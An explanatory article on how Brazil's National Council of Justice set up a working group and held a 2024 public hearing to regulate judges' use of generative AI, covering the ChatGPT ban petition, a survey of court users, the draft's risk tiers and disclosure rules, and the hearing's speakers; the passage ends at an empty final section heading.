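# The working group and 2024 public hearing on generative AI at Brazil's National Council of Justice

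## Why did the Council set up a working group on generative AI?

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ) created the working group on artificial intelligence in the judiciary on 30 November 2023 to propose rules for the courts' use of generative AI, meaning systems that produce or substantially alter text, images, audio, video or code. Its members were judges, prosecutors, lawyers and academics. The process began when a lawyer petitioned the CNJ to stop judges from using ChatGPT, a request the CNJ rejected. The group published a draft in September 2024, held a three-day public hearing on it and approved a revised text in December. The CNJ's full body of councillors voted on a further version in February 2025, and the rule came out in March 2025 as Resolution 615.

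### The CNJ and its 2020 rule

The CNJ oversees the administration and finances of Brazil's courts. Its fifteen members, chaired by the president of the Supreme Federal Court, set plans and targets for the courts, receive complaints against judges and impose disciplinary penalties. They also issue resolutions that bind every court in the country except the Supreme Federal Court. The CNJ does not hear appeals and cannot overturn judgments.

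The CNJ adopted Resolution 332 in August 2020, when Brazil had no specific norms on the governance of AI. Courts were then using AI mostly to sort cases. In a December 2023 interview, Revista CNJ's *Inteligência artificial e justiça* (2023), Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the councillor who later coordinated the working group, said the typical uses were classifying proceedings by type and identifying cases on questions that higher courts had already settled. He said there were 67 such initiatives in 47 courts, and expected that more had appeared since the count.

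The duties in the CNJ's *Resolução nº 332, de 21 de agosto de 2020* (2020) suit tools of that kind. A court with an AI project had to tell the CNJ what it was researching, developing, deploying or using, and for what purpose. It had to avoid duplicating another court's project and deposit its model in Sinapses, the platform on which the CNJ stores, tests, trains, distributes and audits the courts' AI models. Before using a model, the court had to check it for discriminatory tendencies and abandon it if they could not be removed. The court also had to get training data from secure sources, preferably government ones, and keep a copy of the dataset used to train each version.

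This scheme does not suit public chatbots well. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model (LLM), which learns patterns from very large amounts of text and generates language in reply to a prompt. Its answers read as if a person had written them, but they may contain "hallucinations", references to facts or documents that do not exist. A court cannot deposit OpenAI's model in Sinapses or keep a copy of its training data, and no one would think to register a judge's use of ChatGPT in a browser as a court project. The law professor Juliano Maranhão (2024) wrote in *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, a research report for the CNJ, that the popularity of these tools had decentralised the decision to use them and that their use was no longer transparent.

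Parts of Resolution 332 still applied to chatbots. Any model that a court adopted had to respect data protection law and the secrecy of sealed cases. AI could never bind the judge, who had to be able to supervise any system that helped to draft a decision. Those principles made sense for a judge with a ChatGPT account, but the procedures for registering, testing and auditing a model did not.

### The petition to ban ChatGPT

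In early 2023 the lawyer Fábio de Oliveira Ribeiro opened case 0000416-89.2023.2.00.0000 at the CNJ. He asked for an immediate injunction forbidding Brazilian judges to use ChatGPT to issue or justify their decisions. On the merits, he wanted rules allowing them to use it only for recreation.

Ribeiro's main argument rested on the guarantee of the natural judge in Article 5, item LIII, of the constitution, under which only the competent authority may try a case. He reasoned that a judge who asks ChatGPT to assess a dispute transfers to OpenAI a power and a duty that the constitution gives to the judge alone. He also questioned the quality of ChatGPT's work. It had passed an American equivalent of the Brazilian bar examination, but it had done poorly on cases argued before the US Supreme Court, and in one hypothetical case it had overlooked Brazil's specific statute on genocide. The constitutional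 argument is strongest when the chatbot in effect decides the case and weaker when a judge only uses it to tidy a paragraph, though the ban Ribeiro sought on the merits would have covered that use too.

Councillor João Paulo Schoucair, the rapporteur, refused the injunction on 17 February 2023. An urgent order at the CNJ requires a plausible legal claim and a risk of harm from delay, and Schoucair found neither. In the CNJ's *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo 0000416-89.2023.2.00.0000* (2023), he noted that Ribeiro had offered no proof that any Brazilian court was using ChatGPT. He had also searched Sinapses and found no record of the program and no request to use it. That search could hardly have found anything, because courts register the projects on Sinapses and a judge's use of a private account would not appear there. Schoucair left open the possibility of reconsidering and sent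 the file to the CNJ's technology committee, which Bandeira de Mello chaired.

Bandeira de Mello asked the CNJ's information technology department for a technical opinion on 3 March. While the committee waited for it, members planned a public hearing, before the creation of the working group that eventually held one. At a meeting on 11 May 2023, which Schoucair attended, the members agreed to tell the rapporteur that they would take the subject to a hearing, and they opened a period for suggesting guests. The minutes, the CNJ's *Memória de Reunião* (2023), list two early names: Ana Frazão, a professor at the University of Brasília, and Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice.

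The department delivered its opinion on 9 August 2023, signed by its director and by judges who assist the CNJ's presidency. It proposed four measures to reduce the risks of tools built on LLMs, and a working group to assess whether Resolution 332 needed revision. The content of the four measures is not clear from the public record of the case, because the committee's later summary gives only their number. According to the summary, the working group was to cover at least a governance model, auditing, and a definition of permitted, regulated and prohibited uses.

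By the end of October there was also evidence of the kind that Schoucair had lacked in February. On 31 October 2023 Néviton Guedes, who oversees the conduct of judges in the Federal Regional Court of the 1st Region (TRF1), warned them about a case that had reached him. Someone had used a generative AI tool to help draft a judicial act, and the tool had supplied precedents that did not exist. In TRF1's *Circular Coger 33/2023* (2023) Guedes advised against researching case law with open generative tools that the judiciary's oversight bodies had not approved, and reminded judges that they were responsible for the result. He based the warning on Resolution 332, whose general principles were broad enough to support it. But he could only recommend caution, and only in one region.

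The technology committee finished its own opinion some weeks later, and Schoucair reproduced it in full in the final ruling, the CNJ's *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo 0000416-89.2023.2.00.0000* (2024). Bandeira de Mello objected to the procedure Ribeiro had used, because an administrative control proceeding tests the legality of a particular administrative act and Ribeiro had not challenged one. But the committee largely shared his worry. The CNJ may act on its own initiative, and Bandeira de Mello thought the question pertinent and pressing. He found from the minutes of an April 2020 meeting that the group drafting Resolution 332 had been thinking about specific tools that courts would build, alone or with partners. LLMs had since gone beyond what that framework was designed to cover. He also pointed to the European Union's negotiations over its AI Act, a US executive order of 30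 October 2023 and Bill 2338/2023 in the Brazilian Senate, and concluded that the CNJ had to revisit Resolution 332 without delay. The committee would propose a working group to the CNJ's president, Luís Roberto Barroso.

Barroso created the group on 30 November 2023, almost seven months before the plenary unanimously rejected the petition on 21 June 2024. Thirteen councillors voted, and the two seats reserved for the Brazilian Bar Association (OAB) were vacant. Schoucair fixed the procedural defect by reclassifying the case as a general request for measures, then dismissed it on the merits. He wrote that human supervision remained essential and that the use of generative AI called for caution, but that the working group was already studying the matter. He also held that Ribeiro had not shown any use of ChatGPT in the Brazilian courts. Guedes's circular had not named the tool, so it did not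 contradict this finding. The plenary did not decide whether a judge who drafts with a chatbot breaches the guarantee of the natural judge.

Ribeiro did not get the ban he wanted, but his petition led to a rule-making process. It obliged the CNJ's technical staff to compare Resolution 332 with a technology its drafters had not considered, which made the gap in the rules hard to ignore. As recently as October 2022, the plenary had closed another challenge to AI in the courts by citing Resolution 332 and the ordinance that implemented it. Official documents support the connection between the petition and the new process. In the preamble to the ordinance creating the group, Barroso cited the rapporteur's decision in Ribeiro's case, which at that date must have meant an interim decision, most likely that of February 2023. The CNJ cited the committee's opinion again in the preamble to its *Resolução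 nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025).

The Council might have revised its rules even without the petitioner. Foreign regulators were moving, and Bandeira de Mello, the group's coordinator, had his own objections to Resolution 332. In the interview with Revista CNJ he called it already obsolete because it did not deal with generative AI and, in his view, restricted courts too much in buying from private companies. The judiciary, he said, "is not a software house". He did not believe that it could do without generative AI while law firms, prosecutors and government lawyers were using it. But he thought that AI should never replace the judge, offer a single view of the case law or cite invented rulings. Personally he favoured requiring any such tool to present at least two different solutions to a case, so that the judge would have to choose. He therefore started from regulated use, which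 was far from what the petitioner had wanted.

### The mandate and the members

Barroso's Ordinance 338, in the compiled text of the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência n. 338, de 30 de novembro de 2023* (2023), gave the group six tasks. Its proposal had to cover:

1. a governance model for developing, maintaining and using AI;
2. collaboration and the sharing of information about AI tools;
3. auditing, including for security, data protection, reliability and bias;
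4. the mapping and management of risks;
5. permitted, regulated and prohibited uses;
6. the revision of Resolution 332.

The group's assignment covers all three subjects from the August opinion. The main change is in the last item. The department had wanted a group to consider whether Resolution 332 needed revising, and Barroso made the revision part of the assignment.

The group had one year from publication, and its coordinator could ask for an extension. It had to post its activities and meeting records periodically on the CNJ's website and produce a final report on its work and results. It could invite outside experts, form subgroups and propose public hearings to the CNJ's presidency.

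The working group began with seventeen members. The ordinance first listed only fifteen, and the CNJ republished it on 6 December, attributing the mistake to the numbering of the list. The corrected version, the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência n. 338, de 30 de novembro de 2023* (2023), added two judges, one of them Villas Bôas Cueva. On 31 January 2024 Barroso enlarged the group to thirty. The table sorts the members by the title beside each name, and the second count reflects the list after one member was replaced in November 2024.

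| Type of member | First 17 | All 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 9 | 12 |
| CNJ councillor (the coordinator) | 1 | 1 |
| Prosecutors and members of the prosecutors' national council | 1 | 3 |
| Public defender | 0 | 1 |
| Court administrators | 0 | 2 |
| Member of the national data protection council | 1 | 1 |
| Academics | 2 | 5 |
| Lawyers, including the head of the OAB's digital law commission | 3 | 5 |

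Judges thus went from a narrow majority to two fifths of the group, though they were still by far the largest bloc. One of the administrators ran information technology at the Supreme Federal Court, which the CNJ's rules do not bind. Maranhão was among the academics who joined in January. Another newcomer, Rodrigo Badaró, had been the rapporteur for a parallel request that Ribeiro filed with the National Council of the Public Prosecution Service (CNMP). Badaró first shelved the request, then reversed himself and reopened the matter for study in CNMP's *Pedido de Providências nº 1.00085/2023-10* (2023).

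Two of the original members had already worked on a legislative model for AI. Villas Bôas Cueva had chaired the commission of jurists that the Senate set up in 2022 to prepare a bill on AI. Laura Schertel Mendes, who sat on the working group as head of the OAB's digital law commission, had been the Senate commission's rapporteur. That commission's work was the basis of Bill 2338/2023, which sets different duties for different levels of risk.

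The technology committee had spoken of bringing in private bodies and the third sector. Going by the titles on the list, the nearest the group came to this was two professors who also directed the Instituto LGPD, named after Brazil's data protection law. No one held a seat for litigants, consumer or digital rights organisations, court staff unions or companies that sell AI. The public defender, who represents people too poor to pay a lawyer, came closest to speaking for the people the courts judge. No one on the list had the title of computer scientist, although the group had to write rules for auditing models.

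The members divided the work among three subgroups, on governance, model auditing and risk management, according to *Audiência Pública Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2025) by Data Privacy Brasil, a civil society organisation that took part in the hearing. The heading of the December text (CNJ, 2025) shows that the group approved it at its ninth meeting, on 12 December 2024. That was a few days over a year after the ordinance was republished, so the group either obtained an extension or slightly overran its deadline.

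It is unclear how well the working group met its duties to make its work public. Minutes of its nine meetings are hard to find, though the group may have posted them, so it is difficult to tell which members argued for what. There is better evidence of a final report, since the CNJ (2025) cited a report by the working group in the preamble to the version put to the vote in February 2025.

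## What did the September 2024 draft propose, and on what evidence?

The working group's draft sorted the courts' AI systems into three risk levels and let judges use chatbots that their court supplied and monitored. The CNJ published it on 9 September 2024, along with the notice calling the public hearing. Laura Schertel Mendes, the draft's rapporteur, had compiled the three subgroups' proposals into amendments to Resolution 332. The group had commissioned a survey of how judges and court staff used generative AI. The CNJ's research department ran it, with Maranhão as scientific coordinator.

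### The survey of judges and court staff

The researchers adapted a questionnaire that the University of São Paulo's law school had used to study its students' use of generative AI. Their version had 19 questions, mostly multiple choice. On 15 May 2024 the CNJ emailed it to every active judge and court employee, who had from 16 May to 15 June to answer. On 4 June the CNJ also wrote to court presidents to encourage replies. Answering was voluntary, and 1,681 of 18,464 judges (9.1%) and 16,844 of 278,755 staff (6.0%) replied.

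In the CNJ's hearing notice, *Edital de Convocação de Audiência Pública* (2024), Bandeira de Mello called these respondents a representative sample of the judiciary. The evidence for that is weak. Maranhão compared their age and gender with those of the whole judiciary, found the profiles similar and concluded that there was no selection bias. The ages matched closely, but women were somewhat underrepresented. They made up 34% of the judges who responded, compared with 39% of all judges, and about half of the staff who responded, compared with 55% of all staff.

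The more serious problem is that people who are curious about AI are more likely to answer a voluntary survey about it, and neither age nor gender measures curiosity. More than nine in ten respondents wanted training in generative AI, as one would expect from a self-selected group. The survey could also understate use, since judges who doubted that using ChatGPT was lawful had a reason not to tell the CNJ. A large number of replies corrects neither bias. The percentages therefore describe the people who answered and are not a safe guide to the 90% or more who did not. Maranhão claimed only that the method was suitable for a first approximation.

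About half of each group had used a text-generating tool (49.4% of judges and 49.5% of staff), but this included use in private life and study. Only 224 judges and 2,623 staff, or 13% and 16% of respondents, said they had used one at work. Even if the sample is skewed, these counts set a minimum for the number who had done so. The CNJ's survey had collected these responses and closed six days before the plenary held, on 21 June 2024, that the petitioner had not shown any use of ChatGPT in the Brazilian courts.

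Nearly all users had tried ChatGPT, and about a quarter had tried others, such as Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini. Most used these tools rarely or occasionally. Among users, 76% of judges and 90% of staff mainly used free versions, and most of the others paid for their own. Only 5 judges and 94 staff mainly used a version provided by their court.

Users most often asked the chatbot miscellaneous questions or had it generate text, and about half used it for general research. About 15% of the judges who had used the tools searched for case law with them, and about 70% of all the judges surveyed thought generative AI would be useful for this. Maranhão did not object to such searches as long as the user checked that the precedents existed.

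Among judges who had used the tools, 52% said they did not know how to use them properly, 49% did not trust the results and 33% had found many errors or inaccuracies. About 15% worried about whether the use was lawful, and a similar share worried about the lack of regulation. The researchers used ChatGPT to sort the open answers because there were so many. The most common theme was hope for a faster and better service. Respondents also worried about their jobs, colder relations at work and mass-produced decisions that would miss the details of individual cases.

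There is reason to doubt one of the report's most alarming findings, Maranhão's statement that about 85% of judges' assistants did not disclose their use of generative AI at work. The percentage is based on a total of 1,681, which is the number of judges in the survey, not assistants. It seems that 83% of judges said no assistant had told them of using AI, and this would include judges whose assistants never used it. Among staff who had used AI at work, fewer than 40% chose the option that covered both not having told their immediate superior and the question not applying. The 284 judges whose staff had told them were rarely hostile; 63% encouraged the use, and 18% reviewed the work more carefully.

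The public had two days to read the survey report before written comments on the draft were due. The CNJ launched the report at the hearing's opening session on 25 September, according to its programme for the hearing, *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário* (2024).

### The risk tiers

Under Article 7-A of the draft, a court had to classify each AI system before putting it into service. The CNJ's proposed AI committee could change the classification.

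| Level | Main uses covered | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive risk (Art. 7-B) | Systems whose data or results humans cannot review, or whose output binds the user; assessing people's traits or behaviour to judge whether they committed a crime or will reoffend; ranking people by social behaviour or personality to assess their claims; recognising emotions from biometric data | Banned |
| High risk (Art. 7-C) | Other profiling of people; weighing evidence; establishing and interpreting facts in order to apply the law; reaching conclusions on how the law or precedent applies to particular facts; monitoring behaviour through biometrics | General duties, seven further safeguards and an algorithmic impact assessment |
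| Low risk (Art. 7-D) | Sorting, summarising and transcribing; detecting patterns in decisions; statistics; producing texts that support judicial acts; improving finished human work; preparing for a high-risk task; anonymising documents | General duties |

The draft's general duties were light. A court would need internal procedures to keep its systems secure, be open about their use and reduce discriminatory bias. It would also have to deposit every system in Sinapses, and the CNJ would publish a list of the systems with their risk levels.

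For a high-risk system, the court had to use representative data for training and testing, document how the system worked and was built, and keep automatic logs. It also had to state the system's purpose, record how far humans supervised it, take measures against bias and make the results explainable. The impact assessment was a continuing analysis of the system's effects on fundamental rights, and its conclusions would be public. A court could do all this for a model it had built, but it would struggle to show that a commercial LLM's training data were representative.

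This structure followed Bill 2338/2023, which Mendes had also helped to prepare. The drafters left in a reference to obligations defined "in this Law", although they were writing a resolution. *Mapeando riscos da IA no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Caballero, Meier and colleagues, 2024) quoted the bill's clause on courts as it then stood. The clause classed AI that helped judicial authorities investigate facts and apply the law as high risk when it endangered individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law, and it exempted administrative uses. The working group expanded the clause into detailed lists and dropped the condition about freedoms, so using AI to weigh evidence was high risk in an ordinary civil case too.

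The European Union's AI Act, adopted earlier in 2024, is the other model. It classifies AI that helps a judge interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high risk. It exempts some systems that only improve finished human work, detect patterns in decisions or carry out a preparatory task. All three exemptions reappear in the draft's low-risk list. The draft's bans also resemble the European ones but are broader in places. For example, the AI Act prohibits predicting crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, and the working group left out the word "solely".

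### Where drafting ends and deciding begins

Suppose a passenger sues an airline over a cancelled flight. If the judge reads the file, decides that the airline must pay 5,000 reais and asks an LLM to write up the decision, the use is low risk under Article 7-D(IV), which covers texts that help to prepare a judicial act. The judge must supervise the work, settle the final version and decide both the preliminary questions and the merits. If the judge instead uploads the file and asks the LLM who should win and how much, the use is high risk under Article 7-C(IV), which covers using a tool to reach conclusions on how the law applies to the facts and expressly includes calculating damages.

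Much use is likely to fall between these two cases. A judge may tell the model to find for the passenger but let it choose the reasons, the relevant facts and the amount to award. Another may ask for a draft without giving any instructions, then read and sign it. An LLM has no separate step for writing up a decision, because it generates the conclusion in the same way as the rest of the text. The same tool may be low risk for one request and high risk for the next, but the court had to classify it before anyone used it.

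The high-risk definition also depends on what the tool does, while the low-risk one depends largely on what the judge does with the result. A tool that proposes a complete outcome to an attentive judge could meet both definitions, and the working group did not say which should prevail. Article 7-D(V) made the two categories harder to separate by treating preparation for a high-risk task as low risk. Supervision is also not easy to check. Maranhão had warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and a judge who signs a fluent draft after a quick reading has still formally supervised it.

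Whether a use counted as high risk mattered a great deal for LLMs, because Article 8-F prohibited courts from using LLMs acquired by contract for high-risk purposes. If drafting a ruling counted as high risk, a court would have to stop using these LLMs for it, even if it kept logs and assessed the impact.

Caballero and colleagues tested the draft's risk tiers on the 140 projects in the CNJ's 2023 survey of the courts' AI. They worked at the AI governance laboratory of the IDP, a teaching and research institute. Mendes co-directed the laboratory and co-edited the study, so this was not an independent test of her draft. The researchers read the project descriptions on Sinapses and debated the doubtful cases until they agreed. They placed 91 projects only in the low-risk tier, 26 only in the high-risk tier and 2 among the banned uses. Eight descriptions were too vague to classify. The other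 13 projects had functions at more than one level, and the researchers thought they should follow the rules for the highest.

The researchers concluded that most of the courts' AI was low risk. Although they were close to the rapporteur, they did not follow the working group's division between low and high risk. Article 7-D(IV) put supervised drafting aids in the low-risk tier, but the researchers counted any tool that supported or influenced the drafting of judicial acts as high risk and recommended moving that item to the high-risk list.

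Some of the researchers' other classifications were also debatable. Intelligentia, a tool at the Federal Regional Court of the 2nd Region, suggests which of the higher courts' rulings on repetitive claims applies to a case. The researchers called this a conclusion about precedent and therefore high risk, but one could also call it sorting, which is low risk. One of the two projects they classed as banned was an electoral court's system for finding false claims about elections on social media and sending out corrections. They put it under the ban on the ground that it predicts crime, but it is hard to see how it does. The other, from a court in Ceará, estimated the risk that a victim of domestic violence would be attacked again. It fits the ban better because it in effect predicts whether someone will reoffend, but the ban made no exception for protecting victims.

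Only three of the 140 projects used generative AI, so the study hardly tested the tiers on the technology that had prompted the revision. Later figures provide a slightly better test, although they reflect the final rule. In the CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), courts reported 157 projects, including 82 classed as generative and 56 that produced text such as draft rulings. They rated 108 projects low risk and 6 high risk, and had not yet assessed 40. Since only 49 projects were outside the low-risk group, at least seven of the 56 that produced text were rated low risk. The number is probably higher, but the CNJ did not break down the ratings by task.

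### Chatbots and the compulsory footnote

Article 8-E allowed judges and staff to use publicly available chatbots as aids, provided their court enabled, supplied and monitored access. It barred private accounts unless the committee authorised them. The committee could also make an exception where a court offered no tool of its own. Since about 99% of the users in the survey relied mainly on free versions or ones they paid for themselves, the rule would have required most of those using AI at work to change how they used it.

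Before authorising a private account, the committee had to ensure that:

- users had training first;
- the tool only assisted the judge, who had to check its output and remained fully responsible for the decision;
- the provider did not use the courts' data for training or other unauthorised purposes;
- no one entered confidential, sensitive or sealed material without anonymising it or protecting it by other effective means.

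The rules for contracts in Article 8-F covered similar ground. Suppliers had to obey Brazilian data protection law, keep the courts' information secret, provide up-to-date references and offer the option of not storing prompts. But the two articles fit together badly in two respects. A supplier under contract could train on the courts' data if data protection law gave it a legal basis. Article 8-F also banned the use of confidential material without the other article's exception for anonymised files. Read literally, the draft allowed a judge to put an anonymised sealed file into an authorised private account but not into the system the court had bought. The group is very unlikely to have intended this. The two articles repeat each other in several places, and the numbering in Article 8-F jumps from VI to IX, so it was probably an editing problem.

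Both articles required a footnote in the text of a judicial act whenever generative AI had helped to write it, however small its contribution. A judge who had asked ChatGPT to shorten one sentence of a ruling would have had to add the same footnote as one who had asked it to write the whole ruling. Neither would have had to say what the tool had done, so a litigant would have learned that AI was involved but not whether it had influenced the outcome.

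The survey report offered mixed support for this duty. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had recommended disclosure in its draft guidelines for courts. But Maranhão found that the foreign courts with rules or guidance did not require judges to tell outsiders about their use of AI. The British guidance did not require it on the grounds that judges generally have no duty to describe the research or preparatory work behind a ruling. New Zealand's did not require disclosure in the work itself either, but stressed discussing the use of AI within a judge's office. Maranhão was mainly concerned with openness among colleagues, so that someone could review the output, and he recommended that courts supply official tools to encourage this openness. The working group adopted that idea and added a duty to inform the public.

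### The proposed committee

The new AI committee would have twelve members and be chaired by a councillor from the CNJ's technology committee. The other members would be two judges who assist the CNJ, two CNJ staff with experience in the field, one representative of each of the four superior courts, and one each from the OAB, the public prosecution service and the public defender's office. The state and regional courts, which run most of the judiciary's AI projects, would have no seats of their own, and neither would academics or civil society organisations.

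The committee would decide when judges could use private or free licences, taking into account security and the application's risk. It could reclassify a court's system, order an impact assessment, set the method for audits and give courts a deadline to correct failings. Courts would have to report every adverse event to the committee. It would review the lists of banned, high-risk and low-risk uses each year, but only the plenary could change them.

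## Who spoke at the public hearing, and what did they ask for?

The CNJ scheduled 66 talks for 25 to 27 September 2024, plus a keynote by its president, Barroso. The speakers included judges, academics, lawyers, officials, company staff and civil society groups. Data Privacy Brasil asked for clearer risk categories and an oversight committee in each court. A federation of court workers wanted to keep the courts' data away from foreign technology companies. Officials at Rio de Janeiro's state court, three of whom were on the programme, wanted their drafting assistant to count as low risk. For most of the other speakers, only the title of the talk is known.

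### Notice and registration

The CNJ accepted applications to speak from 9 to 16 September. Applicants had to state their technical qualifications and the theme they wanted to address. The organisers would choose speakers by expertise and diversity of views and, where possible, by race, gender, ethnicity and origin. Each speaker would have 10 to 15 minutes, in person or by video link, and the CNJ would not pay travel costs.

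Invited speakers spoke in the mornings and registered speakers in the afternoons. The CNJ asked them to prioritize five themes, which match the first five tasks in the working group's mandate, from governance to permitted and prohibited uses.

The CNJ also let accepted speakers send written comments of up to ten pages, including references, by the last day of the hearing. It did not offer this to the wider public in its notice. Anyone who missed the one-week window to register as a speaker could still sign up to listen, but had no formal way to comment on the draft.

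A week to register was short even for a large court. The AI committee of the Court of Justice of Rio de Janeiro (TJRJ) met to discuss the draft at 4.30 p.m. on the day registration closed, according to TJRJ's *Ata de Reunião Nº 02/2024* (2024). One judge at the meeting stressed the need to register a speaker.

### The speakers

The CNJ put 30 invited talks on five panels. The table sorts them by the affiliation beside each speaker's name.

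| Affiliation | Invited talks |
|---|---|
| Universities | 9 |
| Courts, the CNJ and the federal judges' association | 7 |
| Civil society organisations and foundations | 5 |
| Companies | 3 |
| Presidency of the Republic and the data protection authority | 2 |
| State sections of the OAB | 2 |
| UNESCO | 1 |
| Other (the lawyer Renato Opice Blum, of OBAC) | 1 |

Speakers from universities and the judiciary gave more than half of the invited talks. Four of the nine academics worked abroad. Two others, Fábio Cozman and Marcelo Finger of the University of São Paulo, were AI researchers, a background that was rare in the working group. Judging by the affiliations, no invited speaker came from the public defenders, the public prosecution service or the court workers' unions.

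The two OAB speakers represented its Santa Catarina and Minas Gerais sections, and no speaker was listed for the national OAB. Mendes headed the national OAB's digital law commission, but the CNJ listed her at the opening session under the IDP, where she taught.

Registered speakers gave the other 36 talks. The CNJ did not publish their affiliations, so they cannot be counted in the same way. Three of them, Cláudio Dell'Orto, Daniel Haab and Walter Capanema, had attended the meeting of Rio's AI committee. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a professor at the Federal University of ABC, spoke on subjects that match a set of slides he prepared for FENAJUD, the federation of state court workers. Samara Castro of the Presidency of the Republic gave a talk in each group.

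The registered speakers had at least as much time as the invited ones. Most morning panels had six or seven speakers in an hour and a half, while the early afternoon sessions had seven in two hours. But the short registration period favoured people who already followed the subject and institutions with spare staff. The format also favoured prepared statements over debate, because morning speakers who used their full 15 minutes had almost no time to answer one another.

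Barroso's keynote was scheduled for 11.45 on the first morning. The CNJ listed no title for it, and its content is not known. The CNJ streamed the hearing and promised to keep recordings on its website, but little of what most people said is available in writing. The titles of the talks are an uncertain guide to what speakers thought of the draft. Several afternoon speakers took theirs almost word for word from a theme in the notice, which shows only what they registered to discuss.

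### How strict should the rules be?

Bandeira de Mello called his talk "Artificial intelligence: how and how much to regulate?" He answered that question in *Regulação do uso de IA no Judiciário*, a December 2024 article for the legal website Migalhas. He wanted clear criteria and a judge supervising every use, but he also wanted courts to be free to innovate. The CNJ would monitor them without holding them back too much. He expected courts to have their own generative tools within a few years and thought the current debate would then seem naive, as long as courts avoided irresponsible use or investigated it quickly and openly. He wrote the article more than two months after the hearing, which may have changed his views.

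Rafael Leite Paulo, whom the CNJ listed under both the federal judges' association (Ajufe) and the CNJ itself, spoke on "the risk of being guided by risks" in regulating AI. Only the title of his talk is known, but it suggests that he objected to basing the rule on levels of risk, as the draft did. Chatbots are difficult to classify in advance, which supports that view. But a single set of duties would be either too heavy for transcription software or too light for a system that weighs evidence.

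Ana Frazão, whom the technology committee had suggested as a guest in May 2023, spoke about the risks of AI in the courts. Her later criticism took the opposite side to Leite Paulo's apparent objection. In *Inteligência artificial no Poder Judiciário*, published by the legal news outlet Jota in February 2025, she wrote that the CNJ had relied too much on principles and procedures and had not dealt with several known risks. She thought it too optimistic to expect supplier contracts to solve structural problems, or to let individual judges decide how to use the technology when their court offered no tool. She also objected that the CNJ had classed almost every activity involved in writing a decision as low risk.

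The plenary had approved a revised text eight days earlier, so Frazão was presumably not writing about the September draft. Her last objection applies only partly to that draft, which classed weighing evidence and reaching legal conclusions as high risk. A chatbot that drafts a ruling may do both, though.

### Should criminal cases wait?

Paula Sion de Souza Naves spoke for the Instituto de Defesa do Direito de Defesa (IDDD), which campaigns for the right to a defence. In the title of her talk, she called for postponing the use of generative AI in criminal matters and described human sensitivity as the guide of criminal justice. Postponement went further than the draft, which prohibited systems that predict crime or reoffending but allowed judges to use a chatbot to draft criminal sentences under the general rules.

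Maíra Fernandes spoke for the Instituto Brasileiro de Ciências Criminais (IBCCRIM), a criminal justice institute. According to her title, she wanted tools that outsiders could audit and openness about the data behind them, and she was especially worried that AI would reproduce discrimination in criminal cases. These demands are not a request for a delay, though they are compatible with one.

The argument for a delay is that a mistake in a criminal trial can deprive someone of their liberty, and that courts had little experience with these tools. However, a formal delay would not necessarily stop judges from using them. Most users in the CNJ's survey relied on free chatbots outside their court's control, and some might have kept using them unnoticed. The programme listed no talk against a delay. It is not known how long the IDDD wanted the delay to last or what conditions would end it.

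### What should the parties know?

Paulo Marcondes Brincas of the OAB's Santa Catarina section called transparency the challenge of introducing AI in the courts. Lucas Borges de Carvalho of the national data protection authority (ANPD) spoke on transparency and human supervision. Only the titles of their talks are known, so it is unclear whether either speaker supported the draft's compulsory footnote.

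Alexandre Atheniense of the Minas Gerais section chose a different subject, practical solutions based on generative AI. At a later event held by the state's court (TJMG), he said regulation should balance innovation with ethical limits, according to the court. This statement is too general to show what his section wanted from the CNJ.

Data Privacy Brasil, whose director Bruno Bioni spoke on 26 September, gave more detail in its written contribution (2025). It proposed an "AI label" to identify when and how a court had used automated systems in a case, which would have given litigants more information than the draft's footnote. It also wanted courts to record each step at which they used an LLM and how closely a person had supervised it, and to publish the costs of their systems and the names of those responsible for them.

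At the meeting in Rio, Capanema had raised a problem with another kind of transparency, asking how far a court could explain an algorithm's results, as the draft required for high-risk systems. This is a serious problem when a court uses a commercial LLM, but it does not weaken the case for a label, because a judge can report having used ChatGPT to summarise the evidence without knowing how ChatGPT works.

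Later figures suggest that few litigants learn about AI use when disclosure is left to judges. Under the CNJ's current rules, a judge may choose whether to mention generative AI in a ruling, but the court must log its use internally (Queiroz, 2026, *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA*). According to CNJ data reported in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026), only 5.5% of judges systematically disclose when they use AI.

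### Bias and repeated errors

Caio Machado, listed under Harvard University, spoke on "algorithmic monocultures" and the arbitrariness of language models. A monoculture arises when many decision-makers depend on the same model. Human judges tend to make different mistakes from one another, so an appeal gives someone else a chance to notice an error. If the trial judge and the appeal court use the same LLM, it may mislead them in the same way. The title of Machado's talk shows that he considered this a risk of using LLMs to decide cases, but his evidence and proposals are not known.

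Three other invited speakers addressed discrimination. Tarcízio Silva of the Mozilla Foundation spoke on critical race theory in AI governance. Fernanda Rodrigues of the internet research institute Instituto de Referência em Internet e Sociedade (IRIS) spoke on ethics and anti-discrimination, and Edilene Lobo of the Superior Electoral Court discussed algorithmic bias. Only the titles of these talks are known.

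In his slides, *Contribuição da FENAJUD*, Silveira (2024) set out FENAJUD's demand that every court report on possible bias before starting an AI project and plan how it would prevent, correct and repair any harm. The slides do not mention the hearing, but they contain proposals for the CNJ's resolution and cover the same subjects as his talk. He distinguished between bias from history, from the dataset and from the algorithm. His examples were an Amazon system that excluded women and COMPAS, an American program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, which he associated with racial discrimination.

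It also wanted a ban on using automated systems, including generative AI, to make judicial decisions. The draft already reserved decisions for the judge, so the ban's effect would depend on whether a ruling written by a chatbot for the judge counted as a decision. Silveira did not define the point at which assistance became decision-making.

At the Rio meeting, Haab, who ran the court's technology department, defended an assistant that drew on judges' own past drafts. He argued that judges write those drafts in accordance with the constitutional values of equality and justice. This is a weak answer to concerns about historical bias, because the worry is that past decisions did not always respect those values. But the design might reduce the risk of a monoculture, since an assistant that follows each judge's own drafts would probably vary more between judges than a chatbot without them. It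 could also reinforce a judge's existing habits.

### Who should oversee the systems?

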